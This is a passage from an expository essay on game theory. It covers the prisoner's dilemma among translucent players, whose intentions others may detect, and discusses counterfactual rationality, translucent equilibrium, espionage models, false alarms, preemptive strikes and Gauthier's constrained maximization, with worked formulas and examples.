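For the other direction, they build a set of states in which every surviving strategy is rational. In the ordinary states, each player is certain that the others are using the surviving strategies that are best for her. If she switches, the closest state is one where the others use the surviving strategies that are worst for her. No surviving strategy is minimax dominated by this stage, so the payoff she expects from her present strategy is at least as high as the payoff she would get by switching, and she is rational. In the state after her switch, the others have the same kind of beliefs about their own strategies and switches, so they are rational there too, and the argument repeats at every level.

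The ordinary theory returns if a player's switch to another strategy doesn't change anyone else's strategies or beliefs. Halpern and Pass prove that, under this restriction, common counterfactual belief of rationality allows exactly the rationalizable strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such strategy is defection. Players in both theories are equally selfish and reason equally well, so the theories differ only in what players believe about a switch.

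John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already considered a player who somehow "finds out" his opponent's strategy, an analysis that Halpern and Pass identify with a single round of deletion. Nigel Howard later let players choose rules for responding to each other's strategies, then rules for responding to those rules, and so on through an infinite hierarchy. Halpern and Pass avoid the hierarchy because their players have beliefs about how others would respond but do not choose rules of response. Their approach is closer to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria, in which a player may hold a different belief about the others for each of her own actions.

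### When players know each other's strategies

All four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma are possible under common counterfactual belief of rationality, including the one in which one player cooperates and the other defects. The player who cooperates may do so because she is sure, wrongly, that the other will too.

An equilibrium should not rest on a mistake like that, so Halpern and Pass also assume that players know which strategies the others are using. The cooperator then knows that she will get −c and that she would get at least 0 by defecting. No belief about the other player's reaction can make her prefer −c, so this outcome is not an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, because each player gets b − c and can believe that switching would bring 0. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

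An outcome is *individually rational* if each player gets at least as much as she could guarantee herself by choosing the strategy with the best worst case. Halpern and Pass prove the general rule that the equilibrium outcomes are those that survive the repeated deletion and are also individually rational when everyone is limited to surviving strategies.

An outcome can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a player chooses between a safe option worth 100 and a risky one worth either 150 or 50, depending on what another player does. The other player gets 0 whatever happens. Both options survive deletion, because the risky one might yield 150. But if the first player knows that the other's choice makes the risky option worth 50, she will take the 100. In the number game, by contrast, two players who both announce 2 get more than the 1.5 each could guarantee, but 2 does not survive deletion.

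If Halpern and Pass require only common belief of rationality, without the counterfactual part, every individually rational outcome becomes possible. Two players could then settle on 2, each fearing that the other would respond to a higher number by announcing 1. Adding the counterfactual part rules out punishments that no rational player would carry out. In a program equilibrium, where players submit computer programs that read each other, these punishments can work because the program carries them out automatically. The counterfactual part makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, since the punishment there is to defect.

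### Translucent equilibrium

Capraro and Halpern wanted an equilibrium for populations in which some people cooperate and others defect. They imagine players who are drawn at random from a population and revise their beliefs as they see how often people cooperate. If this process settles, each player should be making a best response, and her beliefs should match what people do.

A *translucent equilibrium* assigns a probability to each player's use of each strategy. There must be a collection of states in which every player is rational, uses only strategies that have positive probability, considers only states in the collection possible, and has beliefs about the others that match the assigned probabilities. Capraro and Halpern prove that this is equivalent to a much simpler condition. For every strategy a player uses with positive probability, and every alternative to it, the others could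 respond to the switch in a way that leaves her no better off.

A translucent equilibrium does not require the response to a player's switch to be rational, so two players who announce 2 in the number game are in one. Every Nash equilibrium is also a translucent equilibrium, because a player may always believe that nobody would react to a switch.

In the prisoner's dilemma, either nobody cooperates or each player cooperates with a probability β that satisfies βb ≥ c. With b = 3 and c = 1, β must be at least 1/3. If Capraro and Halpern also fix α, the condition becomes αβb ≥ c, as in the previous section. The first condition is the case α = 1, in which players are certain that others would notice.

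The mixed equilibria are odd because cooperators earn less than the defectors around them. In the earlier example with b = 6, c = 1, α = 0.3 and β = 0.6, a cooperator expects 2.6 and would expect 2.52 if she switched, but a person who intended to defect from the start expects 3.6. In Capraro and Halpern's construction, the others may notice a switch but not a defection planned from the start. Cooperators keep cooperating because they believe the others might notice if they switched.

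That belief may be hard to maintain if people can see how well others do. If planned defections were as noticeable as switches, the defector in this example would also expect 2.52, and cooperating would be better for everyone. The formal model therefore covers a narrower kind of detection than the guilty look or leaked board decision that motivates it.

### The accomplices' lawyer

Salcedo (2013), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, independently reached the same deletion procedure. He uses *conjectures* instead of states and closest-state functions. A conjecture gives a player a separate belief about what the others will do for each action the player might take. An action is possible if it is a best response to some conjecture in which the others also choose possible actions. Halpern and Pass call this *conjectural rationalizability*, and Salcedo calls it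 *counterfactual rationalizability*. He calls minimax domination *absolute domination* and proves that repeatedly deleting absolutely dominated actions leaves exactly the possible ones.

Salcedo also asks where such conjectures could come from, and what people can achieve in a single interaction if they cannot sign contracts, make side payments or delegate their decisions. He adapts an example by Ko Nishihara in which the two arrested accomplices hire a lawyer who attends both of their negotiations with the prosecutor. The lawyer recommends silence to each of them unless the other has already confessed, in which case he recommends confessing. The lawyer tells them nothing else, so neither knows whether he is the first to be asked.

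Suppose each accomplice thinks he is equally likely to be first or second. If he stays silent, he gets b − c. If he confesses and is second, it is too late for the other to react, and he gets b. If he confesses and is first, the lawyer advises the other to confess too, and he gets 0. Confessing is therefore worth b/2 on average, and silence is at least as good when

b − c ≥ b/2, or b ≥ 2c.

This is αβb ≥ c with α = ½ and β = 1. Here, though, α is the actual chance of acting early enough to be caught, and an accomplice who understands the arrangement will believe it.

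Changing the odds of going first does not help. If one accomplice goes first with probability θ, he stays silent only if θb ≥ c. The other goes first with probability 1 − θ and stays silent only if (1 − θ)b ≥ c. Adding the two conditions gives b ≥ 2c again. Salcedo calls the outcomes such a mediator can produce *interdependent-choice equilibria* and proves that no arrangement meeting his restrictions can produce any others.

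So if b is 1.5 and c is 1, no such arrangement can ensure that both players cooperate. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium in Halpern and Pass's theory, because each player can believe that the other would certainly respond to a defection. Both beliefs are consistent with everyone being rational, but they can't both be true if players observe only completed actions, since only one player can act first. Leaked plans might expose both players at once, which would avoid Salcedo's limit provided that neither could secretly change plans after the leak.

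### Do these beliefs permit almost anything?

An obvious objection to Halpern and Pass's theory is that a player can justify nearly any strategy by imagining a terrible response to every alternative. She may even think that the other player would cooperate if she defected and defect if she cooperated. The theory does not require these beliefs to have a cause, such as a leak or a telltale expression.

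The objection is largely right about the games in this literature. In the traveler's dilemma, claiming the minimum L guarantees L, and no other claim guarantees as much. Every claim could pay at least L, so players can never delete any of them. With claims from 180 to 300, the theory allows all 121, whether the penalty is 5 or 180. Players also cannot delete any contribution to a public good or any price in Bertrand competition. Salcedo remarks that "most games of interest have no absolutely dominated actions." This is a drawback for predicting behavior, but Salcedo counts it in favor of his results because it means that requiring punishments to be rational rarely narrows what a mediator can achieve.

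The equilibrium version excludes more outcomes, because a player who knows what the others are doing will not accept less than she can guarantee herself. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out one-sided cooperation but allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, without indicating which to expect.

The theorem is more useful for ruling strategies out. If a strategy fails the deletion test, no assumption about how intentions are detected, whether through leaks, blushes or spies, can make it reasonable among players who trust each other's rationality. Passing the test shows only that at least one such assumption would make the strategy reasonable. Whether a particular assumption is believable depends on how likely detection is and how the other player would respond, and Halpern and Pass deliberately leave both open.

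### Limiting what a switch can change

Halpern and Pass suggest a more restrictive model for players who are only slightly translucent. A player's counterfactual beliefs about the others must stay within ε of her actual beliefs, so imagining a switch in strategy can change the probability she gives to any event by at most ε. Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary rationalizable strategies, while ε = 1 removes the restriction and gives the model described above.

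They leave the general theory of this model to future work, but the prisoner's dilemma is easy to work out. By defecting, a player saves c. Her estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate can fall by at most ε, so she can expect to lose at most εb. If she thinks he is at least ε likely to cooperate, some permitted belief makes cooperation rational exactly when

εb ≥ c.

When b is 3 and c is 1, ε must be at least one third. In the lawsuit example, where a suit costs its target ten times what it brings in, an ε of 10 percent is enough. Halpern and Pass use this example to show that even a small ε can make cooperation rational.

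With the restriction, the theory also gives different results for games that it otherwise treats alike. In the traveler's dilemma, the earlier detection thresholds of about 3 and 37 percent also apply to ε. If ε is 10 percent, two travelers who are sure of each other can both claim 300 when the penalty is 5, but not when it is 180. Goeree and Holt found a difference in the same direction.

Capraro and Halpern's α imposes a limit of this kind in two-player games. When a player switches, her estimate of the probability that the other player will cooperate falls by αβ, so her beliefs fit the ε-model whenever αβ is at most ε. But Capraro and Halpern also specify that anyone who notices the switch will defect, whereas the ε-model limits only how much her estimate changes.

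Patty (2021), in *Root Dominance*, takes a different approach to players who think they might be observed. One strategy *root dominates* another if it is never worse, and is strictly better whenever at least one opponent is making a best response to it. In Patty's example, two people can each choose one of two activities or stay out. If both stay out, each gets 1, and either would still get 1 by going alone, so staying out is a Nash equilibrium. But if one noticed the other going to her favorite activity, he would want to join her, and she would get 2 or 3. Even a slight chance of being noticed therefore gives her a reason to go.

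Patty's procedure deletes staying out, but Halpern and Pass's does not, because the best payoff from staying out equals the worst payoff from turning up. The two theories also differ on the prisoner's dilemma. Root dominance deletes everything that ordinary strict dominance deletes, so it deletes cooperation immediately. Observation can break a tie in Patty's theory, but it cannot offset the certain loss of c.

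## Punishing a defection before it happens

In the models so far, a player needs only a belief about how others would respond if she switched to defecting. Other game theorists model the leak and the response as separate moves, which lets them ask whether someone who learned of a planned defection would really punish it.

### Rules for responding to a plan

The simplest case is von Neumann and Morgenstern's player who "finds out" his opponent's strategy. In the passage that Halpern and Pass quote, von Neumann and Morgenstern admit that the rules of the game forbid this. They suggest that he may have learned the strategy from earlier plays, but decline to say more about how he finds out.

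Suppose player 2 in a prisoner's dilemma learns player 1's move before making his own. He can choose among four rules: always cooperate, always defect, do what player 1 does, or do the opposite. Like the second of Hume's farmers, he does best by defecting whatever player 1 does, so player 1 defects too.

Nigel Howard's metagames add a second layer, in which player 1 chooses how to respond to player 2's rule. Suppose player 2's rule is to match player 1's move, and player 1 cooperates only with that rule. Both then cooperate. If player 2 changed to always defecting, player 1 would defect too, and player 2 would get 0. If he changed to either of the remaining rules, he would cooperate while player 1 defected, and get −c. Player 1 would also get 0 if she defected against the matching rule. Neither can gain by changing, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

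One layer fails because player 2 can exploit a cooperator without facing any response. With two layers, each player risks a response from the other if they defect. But it is hard to say what these rules correspond to outside the mathematics, since two people cannot each wait to see how the other will respond. Halpern and Pass write that such hierarchies "have not proven useful when dealing with applications."

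Halpern and Pass had other reasons for not writing out leaks as moves, besides the endless chain of responses and the unclear meaning of "intending." The modeler would have to fix the probability of every possible leak in advance and decide what a player does when he suspects a change of plan but has heard nothing. The models below avoid these difficulties by limiting who can see what, and when.

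### Buying a look at the other player's plan

In Solan and Yariv's *Games with espionage* (2004), both players choose their strategies before play begins, and only one of them can pay for noisy information about the other's choice. Capraro and Halpern contrast this with their own model, where information is free and every player may be translucent.

For games where each player has two options, Solan and Yariv find that the price of information determines whether the spy buys it, but not which information she buys. They also find that she acts on the report as if it were certain, although it is only probably right. She does so because a report that would not change her action is not worth paying for.

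By the same reasoning, nobody would pay to spy in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The spy would defect whatever they learned, so the other player has no reason to cooperate. In an earlier version, *Games with Espionage* (1998), Solan and Yariv tie the existence of equilibria with spying to how the outcome of ordinary play compares with the *Stackelberg* outcome, which the players would get if one committed to a choice first and the other saw it. In the prisoner's dilemma the two outcomes are the same, because a player who had to commit first would defect.

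Spying does make a difference in the *chain-store game*. A shopkeeper is considering opening in a town where a chain already has a branch. If he opens, the chain can share the market with him or start a price war that hurts both of them. The chain would like to threaten a price war, but once the shop is open, sharing is more profitable, so the threat is not credible. If the chain must commit to a policy beforehand and the shopkeeper can spy on it, a policy of fighting may keep him out. Solan and Yariv find that when spying is cheap enough, some chains fight and others share. Their policies have to vary, because a shopkeeper who already knew the chain's policy would not pay to spy.

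Being spied on can therefore be an advantage. *Theoretical Models of Industrial Espionage* (Barrachina Monfort, 2012) studies a monopolist that may expand its capacity to keep a rival out, and a rival whose spying gives it a signal of whether the monopolist has expanded. Suppose both firms know how accurate the signal is, and a monopolist sure of the rival's entry would gain by expanding. Above a certain accuracy, the rival gains nothing from spying, and the monopolist does best if the signal is perfect. Barrachina Monfort concludes that the monopolist should subsidize the spying. If only the rival knows how accurate its signal is, however, the rival profits from accuracy and the monopolist would rather not be spied on.

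Even a small chance of error can undo these effects. In *Induced Price Leadership and (Counter-)Spying Rivals' Play under Incomplete Information* (2019), Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter consider two firms that sell similar products, one of which learns the other's price before setting its own. Both firms then charge more and, if their costs are equal, both earn more. But if each firm knows the other's costs, this outcome disappears when there is even a tiny chance that the spy's report is wrong. The spying firm can work out what its rival ought to charge, so it attributes any surprising report to error and ignores it. The rival then gains nothing by setting a high price for the spy to see, and both firms return to the prices they would charge without spying.

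The economist Kyle Bagwell published the general form of this result in 1995. Fan and colleagues avoid it by assuming that each firm's costs are private, so the spy learns something it could not have worked out. They also mention experiments in which people pay for information that is slightly noisy or costly, so real players may not reason as strictly as the players in Bagwell's model.

### A small leak in a long relationship

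A very small chance that one player's action will leak to the other does not support cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. *Informationally Robust Equilibria* builds on Arthur Robson's idea that one player may learn the other's action before deciding, and examines what happens as the probability of this shrinks toward zero. The equilibria that remain in the limit are Nash equilibria of the original game, so the only one left in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

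In *Information leakage forces cooperation*, Matsui (1989) studies two players who each choose a complete plan for an infinitely repeated game. As Fan and colleagues describe the model, there is a small probability that one or both players learn the other's plan exactly before play starts and can revise their own. Matsui concludes that this leakage forces cooperation.

A short calculation shows why mutual defection is unstable in such a game. Suppose both players plan to defect in every round, and one of them considers changing to GRIM, which cooperates until the other player defects. If he hasn't seen her plan, he defects as before. She loses c in the first round and nothing after that. If he has seen it, which happens with probability ε, he realizes that she will cooperate for as long as he does, and he revises his plan to cooperate. With w again the chance of another round, she then expects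 (b − c)/(1 − w). GRIM is the better plan when

ε(b − c)/(1 − w) > (1 − ε)c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and a 1 percent chance of a leak, she should change plans if the relationship will last about 50 rounds or more on average.

The leak here exposes an offer to cooperate that the other player would otherwise have missed, not a planned lawsuit as in the boardroom. Even an unlikely leak can matter, because the cooperation it starts may last a long time. The argument depends on that future cooperation, so it doesn't apply to two strangers who will never meet again.

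### Plans that stay open until a deadline

Yuichiro Kamada and Michihiro Kandori's *Revision Games* (2020) comes closer to the boardroom story. Before a deadline, each player prepares an action that the other can see. They can revise these actions only at random times, and at the deadline they carry out whatever they have prepared. A player who prepares early to defect therefore gives the other a chance to respond before either has acted.

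This is still not enough to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where it unravels much as it does in a repeated game with a known last round. If a chance to revise comes just before the deadline, another is very unlikely, so both players defect. At a slightly earlier chance, the reward for cooperating could come only in the short gap before those final moments, and it is too unlikely to be worth c. The same reasoning applies to every earlier chance, back to the start.

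Cooperation can survive if the players can cooperate by degrees. Suppose each player chooses an amount x, which adds x to the other player's payoff and subtracts x²/2 from her own. In a single game, a selfish player would choose 0 whatever the other did, but the two do best together if both choose 1, which gives each a payoff of ½. Suppose also that both players can revise their choices at the same moments, which come once a minute on average. They agree to prepare 1 while at least a minute remains, and after that to prepare x = t when t minutes remain. If either departs from this plan, both prepare 0 from the next chance on.

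A player who drops to 0 with t minutes left saves t²/2, but only if no further chance comes, which has probability e^(−t). If another chance does come, she loses the cooperation that would have followed, and the expected loss is

∫₀ᵗ (s − s²/2)e^(−s) ds = e^(−t)t²/2.

This exactly cancels the expected gain, so she has no reason to depart from the agreement. If they start at least a minute before the deadline, each player's expected payoff is 1/e, or about 0.37, which is 74 percent of the payoff from full cooperation.

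The agreement holds because a small contribution requires very little sacrifice compared with the benefit it provides. As the deadline approaches, the players can reduce the contributions they prepare until the temptation to cheat is as small as the remaining chance of punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation stays at c until the end.

People can do better than this theory suggests, even in the prisoner's dilemma, if they can react quickly. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea's *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012) reports an experiment in which pairs played for 60 seconds, switching between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, while their payoffs accumulated. In most versions of the game, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent. When Friedman and Oprea divided the minute into eight periods with one choice in each, they found less than half as much cooperation,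 and when people made only a single choice, there was almost none. In further sessions, cooperation rose almost steadily as the periods became shorter. With one-second periods, it came close to the level reached when players could switch at any moment.

Selfish players who know which period is the last should defect throughout, however short the periods are. But how much a player gains by defecting first depends on how quickly her partner can respond. In a one-minute game, a player who defects one period before her partner gets the extra payoff from defecting for an eighth of the minute if there are eight periods, and for a sixtieth of it if there are 60. People who ignore gains that small can keep cooperating almost to the end.

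Friedman and Oprea's players responded to defections that had already begun, which they saw on a screen. The experiment is strong evidence that a fast response supports cooperation, but it doesn't show that people can detect a defection before it starts.

### Which punishments are credible?

A threat is *credible* if the player who made it would want to carry it out when the time came. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who notices a planned defection can credibly threaten to withdraw her cooperation, because doing so saves her c. She doesn't need to be angry or have a reputation to protect. Capraro and Halpern call defection the "safe" strategy.

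A player who has noticed nothing could also save c by switching, and only the chance that the other player would notice the switch in time deters her. As in the boardroom, each player must still be observable after she has looked at the other.

Doubtful evidence makes even a withdrawal of cooperation less certain. Suppose a player sees signs of a planned defection and thinks they are genuine with probability q. If they aren't, the other player is cooperating and may notice her withdrawal. She expects (1 − q)b − c if she goes on cooperating and (1 − α)(1 − q)b if she withdraws, so withdrawing is better only when

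α(1 − q)b < c.

With b = 6, c = 1 and α = 0.5, she should punish in advance only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the other player will defect.

Fines and attacks are harder to make credible. Suppose a player must give up k of her own payoff to penalize someone who plans to defect. If the defection will go ahead anyway, she gets nothing in return in a single game. A selfish player wouldn't do this, so a planner who knows she is selfish can ignore the threat, just as the shopkeeper could ignore the chain's. If the attack also prevents a defection that would reduce her payoff by L, attacking is worthwhile when qL > k. She would then attack to protect herself, whether or not she had threatened anyone.

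Bagwell's problem also applies to deterrence. If a threat is so effective that nobody plans to defect, every alarm is false and q is zero. A selfish player would not give up k to attack someone she knows to be innocent, and she should also keep cooperating as long as αb > c. But if people ignore alarms, defecting becomes safe again. Selfish players will take noisy evidence seriously only if there are some real defectors, just as the spying firm took its report seriously only because it did not already know its rival's costs.

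Punishing someone on secret evidence also reveals that you have it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who listens to a target over several periods. If the spy acts boldly on what he hears, the target finds him out. If he does nothing, the target becomes less suspicious and more likely to send truthful messages, which makes bold action more tempting later. They also note that people who may be spied on have a reason to obscure their plans. In *Entry and espionage with noisy signals*, the monopolist can interfere with the rival's signal.

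Potential defectors will hold back only if they know that others may be watching. But that knowledge also gives them a reason to hide their plans, which lowers the probability of detection. Capraro and Halpern treat this probability, α, as fixed. That assumption suits involuntary signals like blushing better than corporate plans, which executives can conceal with a lawyer's help.

### False alarms

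Capraro and Halpern assume that nobody mistakes a cooperator for a defector. Their condition, αβb > c, is easy to extend to observers who do make this mistake, although the extension is not theirs. Let φ be the false-alarm probability, the chance that an observer mistakes a player who intends to cooperate for one who intends to defect. Suppose an observer who thinks he has detected a defection always defects.

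A player who cooperates now gets b only if the other player was going to cooperate and does not misread her. She expects

(1 − φ)βb − c.

If she switches to defecting, she expects (1 − α)βb, as before. Cooperating is better when

(1 − φ)βb − c > (1 − α)βb,

which simplifies to

**(α − φ)βb > c.**

The deterrent effect of early punishment depends on how much more often the observer suspects defectors than cooperators, because someone who will be suspected whatever she does may as well defect.

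If b = 6, c = 1 and β = 0.6, α − φ must be more than about 0.28. A very suspicious observer notices 90 percent of planned defections but also suspects 80 percent of cooperators. A player facing him expects −0.28 if she cooperates and 0.36 if she defects, so she should defect. Another observer notices only 40 percent of planned defections but suspects just 5 percent of cooperators. With him, she expects 2.42 from cooperating and 2.16 from defecting, so she should cooperate even though he misses most planned defections.

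When detection is weak, the condition allows only a small false-alarm probability. The player in the earlier example, with α = 0.3, only slightly preferred to cooperate. She should defect if the false-alarm probability is more than about 2 percent.

An observer can often choose how suspicious to be. Suppose he judges people by how nervous they seem, on a scale where cooperators average 0 and people who plan to defect average 1. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. He suspects anyone who scores above a cutoff, so lowering the cutoff raises both α and φ.

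| Cutoff | α | φ | Her expected payoff from cooperating | Her expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 2.36 | 2.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.49 | 1.11 |
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

She should cooperate only with the observer in the middle row, because the trusting observer misses too many defectors and the suspicious one punishes too many cooperators. If the two groups' averages were less than about 0.7 apart, no cutoff would give her a reason to cooperate.

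Even the middle observer lowers her expected payoff from cooperating, from 2.60 if nobody ever misread her to 1.49. If two players both intend to cooperate and both use his cutoff, the chance that neither misreads the other is only 48 percent. Mistakes may also spread, because a player who withdraws after a false alarm now does intend to defect, and the other player may notice and defect in turn.

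### Striking first

False alarms are more dangerous when people respond to them by attacking. Suppose 5 percent of people plan to attack. An observer notices 90 percent of them but also suspects 10 percent of peaceful people. In a thousand encounters, she raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the people she suspects are peaceful.

A player who would lose 1 by striking first and 10 if attacked should strike whenever she thinks an attack is more than 10 percent likely. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is 32 percent, so she strikes. Each strike is a sensible precaution given what she knows, but most strikes hit people who meant no harm.

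The problem gets worse if the other side reasons in the same way. A peaceful player who has noticed nothing alarming about her opponent still faces a 10 percent chance that he has misread her and will strike in what he takes to be self-defense. The small chance that he planned to attack all along and she failed to notice brings the total probability of a strike to about 10.5 percent. That is just above her limit, so she should strike even without a warning sign. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

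In *Preemptive Strike* (2013), Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi tested whether fear alone can lead people to attack. In their game, either of two players could pay a small sum to inflict a much larger loss on the other and remove the other's ability to attack. The attacker gained nothing except safety. People attacked more often when their partner could also attack, which suggests they acted out of fear rather than spite. Klaus Abbink and Thomas de Haan's *Trust on the Brink of Armageddon* (2014) studies the same kind of distrust using what they call a first-strike game.

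Simunovic and her colleagues gave players no sign of what their partners intended, so the experiment cannot show how people weigh an unreliable warning. In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (2017), Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser study that problem in a theoretical model of a nation that wants a nuclear bomb and an enemy that relies on intelligence to decide whether to attack.

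### Is it fair to punish a plan?

Even when an alarm is correct, there is a moral objection to punishing someone who has not yet done anything wrong. The philosopher Christopher New challenged this objection in *Time and Punishment* (1992), arguing that if we know beyond reasonable doubt that someone will commit an offense, it need not be unjust to punish him beforehand. Saul Smilansky replied in *The Time to Punish* (1994) that a person who has not yet acted can still change his mind, and that respecting him as a moral agent means leaving him free to do so.

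Smilansky's reply is especially strong when players are translucent, because the theory depends on players being able to change their plans. A player who intends to defect can still decide not to, and an observer who punishes her at once takes that possibility away.

A defender of the theory can answer that withholding cooperation is not a penalty. Nobody is entitled to a stranger's gift of b, and someone who expects nothing back may keep her money without accusing or harming anyone. She also needs much less evidence than a court would. This seems right about favors between strangers, but it does not cover every prisoner's dilemma. In the lawsuit example, withdrawing cooperation means suing, which inflicts a loss instead of withholding a gift. The answer is also weaker when the other player has a prior claim to cooperation, such as a promise.

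A gentler response would be to warn the planner and let her reconsider. A firm that heard of a coming lawsuit could call its rival and offer to forget the matter if the rival dropped the suit. If the rival agreed and kept its word, neither firm would sue.

But if everyone expects a warning, a plan to defect carries no risk. A player can intend to defect, go ahead if nobody notices, and return to cooperating if somebody does. Without false alarms, she expects βb if she goes undetected and βb − c if she is detected, or βb − αc overall. Unless detection is certain, that is more than the βb − c she would get by intending to cooperate from the start. To deter her, the other player must be willing to defect even though she could still change her mind.

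## Character that others can read before the game

A player risks little by planning to defect if she can drop the plan as soon as somebody notices it. A lasting disposition is harder to drop. If a company sues whenever it can win, rivals who know this can decide how to treat it before any dispute begins. In Capraro and Halpern's model, others may sense a player's switch from one strategy to another within a single game. The philosopher David Gauthier and the economist Robert Frank asked instead what sort of character benefits a person if others can recognize it.

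### Constrained maximizers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, so in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma she defects. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, provided the arrangement benefits her and is roughly fair, and defects against everyone else. She keeps her side of a bargain even when the other player has already kept his and can no longer respond. Concern for reputation doesn't explain this, since a straightforward maximizer would worry about her reputation too.

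Gauthier argues that people can do better as constrained maximizers than as straightforward maximizers if others can see their character. When everyone's character is fully visible, constrained maximizers cooperate only with each other. Each then expects x(b − c), where x is the share of constrained maximizers, and a straightforward maximizer gets 0. Gauthier also gives an argument against his own view. If a person's disposition doesn't affect how likely others are to cooperate with her, the usual case for defecting applies to character too, and she does better as a straightforward maximizer.

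Gauthier doesn't claim that people are so easy to read. He calls them translucent, by which he means, as Koons (1994) explains in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, that each person has a reasonably good chance of identifying how another makes decisions. To find out how good the chance must be, Gauthier sets the payoff from exploiting a cooperator at 1 and the exploited player's payoff at 0. The other symbols are:

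- u′, the payoff when both players defect
- u″, the payoff when both cooperate, which is higher than u′ but less than 1
- r, the share of constrained maximizers in the population, everyone else being a straightforward maximizer
- p, the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and cooperate
- q, the probability that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognize him while he recognizes her, so that he exploits her

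Players meet at random. A constrained maximizer gets u′ unless she cooperates with one of her own kind or trusts the wrong person, so she expects

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximizer gets u′ unless he finds a victim, so he expects

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

The first is larger when rp(u″ − u′) > rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′. Dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives

**p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].**

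This matches the condition that *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) quotes from Gauthier's article "Maximization Constrained". The first term on the right compares what a defector gains from a successful deception with what a cooperator gains from a successful recognition. The second term covers a cooperator's losses to defectors and grows as cooperators become rare.

With u′ = 1/3, u″ = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so p must be more than three times q. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, both types expect 0.4. If p rises to 0.8, a constrained maximizer expects about 0.43 and a straightforward one still expects 0.4.

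### How well people must read each other

Payoffs of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 describe a prisoner's dilemma in which b is twice c. For any b and c, Gauthier's condition simplifies to

p/q > 1 + c/[r(b − c)].

The right-hand side is always more than 1. If people can't distinguish the two dispositions at all, p equals q and everyone should be a straightforward maximizer, as the textbook account implies. How much better they must do depends on how many constrained maximizers there are:

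| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | Required p/q when b = 2c | Required p/q when b = 3c |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 6 |
| 25% | 5 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The first few constrained maximizers in a population of defectors therefore do badly, because they seldom meet anyone worth cooperating with and lose c whenever they trust a defector. When b = 2c and p is three times q, being a constrained maximizer is better than defecting only if more than half the population already consists of them.

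In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) objects that Gauthier's argument works only for one person entering a population of simple rule-followers. The formula takes r as given. If everyone else is also deciding what sort of person to be, r depends on their decisions, but each of them needs to know r before deciding. A population of straightforward maximizers has no reason to change, so Gauthier hasn't shown that rational people starting from there would become constrained maximizers.

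Franssen also corrects the model for accidental exploitation. One constrained maximizer may recognize another who fails to recognize her, in which case she cooperates and he defects. Gauthier's formula treats such a pair as if both had defected. In the game with b and c, the correction is simple. Let s be the probability that a constrained maximizer trusts another constrained maximizer, and m the probability that she trusts a straightforward one. She pays c whenever she trusts someone, and gets b whenever another constrained maximizer trusts her, so she expects

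rs(b − c) − (1 − r)mc.

A straightforward maximizer expects rmb. Being constrained is better when s/m > 1 + c/[r(b − c)], the same threshold as before. For this to hold in an evenly divided population with b = 2c, people must trust cooperators more than three times as often as they trust defectors.

This also shows how reading a disposition differs from detecting a plan. In terms of detection and false alarms, s is 1 − φ and m is 1 − α, and the condition becomes

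(α − φ)rb > c[r(1 − φ) + (1 − r)(1 − α)].

The left-hand side is the same as in the earlier condition for plans, (α − φ)βb > c, with r in place of β. On the right, c is now multiplied by the probability that a constrained maximizer trusts the person she meets. She saves c whenever she is suspicious, so the condition is easier to satisfy. With b = 6, c = 1 and 60 percent cooperators, the most trusting observer in the earlier example (α = 0.31, φ = 0.07) could not deter a planned defection, but if everyone reads character as well as that observer, being a constrained maximizer is worthwhile by a small margin.

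### Which cooperators should a cooperator trust?

Constrained maximization is one of several cooperative dispositions. The philosopher Peter Danielson proposed *reciprocal cooperation*, which means cooperating only with people whose cooperation depends on yours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it does as well as constrained maximization against most opponents and better against unconditional cooperators, because it gains b from exploiting them instead of b − c from cooperating. This harms innocent people, but sparing them can let defectors return. Where everybody cooperates, unconditional cooperators do as well as anyone else, so their numbers can grow until defectors have enough victims.

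Gauthier also wanted to show that it is rational to insist on fair terms. He calls people *narrowly compliant* if they cooperate only when they get at least a fair share of the gains, and *broadly compliant* if they accept any deal that leaves them better off than no deal. If everyone were broadly compliant, some people would profit by holding out for most of the gains. Narrow compliance prevents this because narrowly compliant people refuse such terms.

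Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a gap in this argument. Narrowly compliant people deter bullies, which benefits everyone, but a broadly compliant person enjoys the same protection and can also make deals with the bullies who remain. Koons illustrates the problem with another prisoner's dilemma, in which two people get 2 each if both are narrow and 1 each if both are broad. If they differ, the broad one gets 3 and the narrow one gets 0. Each therefore prefers to be broad, whatever the other does.

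Koons proposes shunning the free riders as well. A person with his *recursively narrow* disposition demands a fair share and deals only with others who have the same disposition. The definition is circular, but Koons builds it up in levels, starting from ordinary narrow compliance. Each level adds a refusal to deal with anyone who falls short of the level below. The two people then get 3 each if both are narrow and 2 each if both are broad. If they differ, the narrow one gets 0 and the broad one gets 1. When both are narrow, neither gains by becoming broad.

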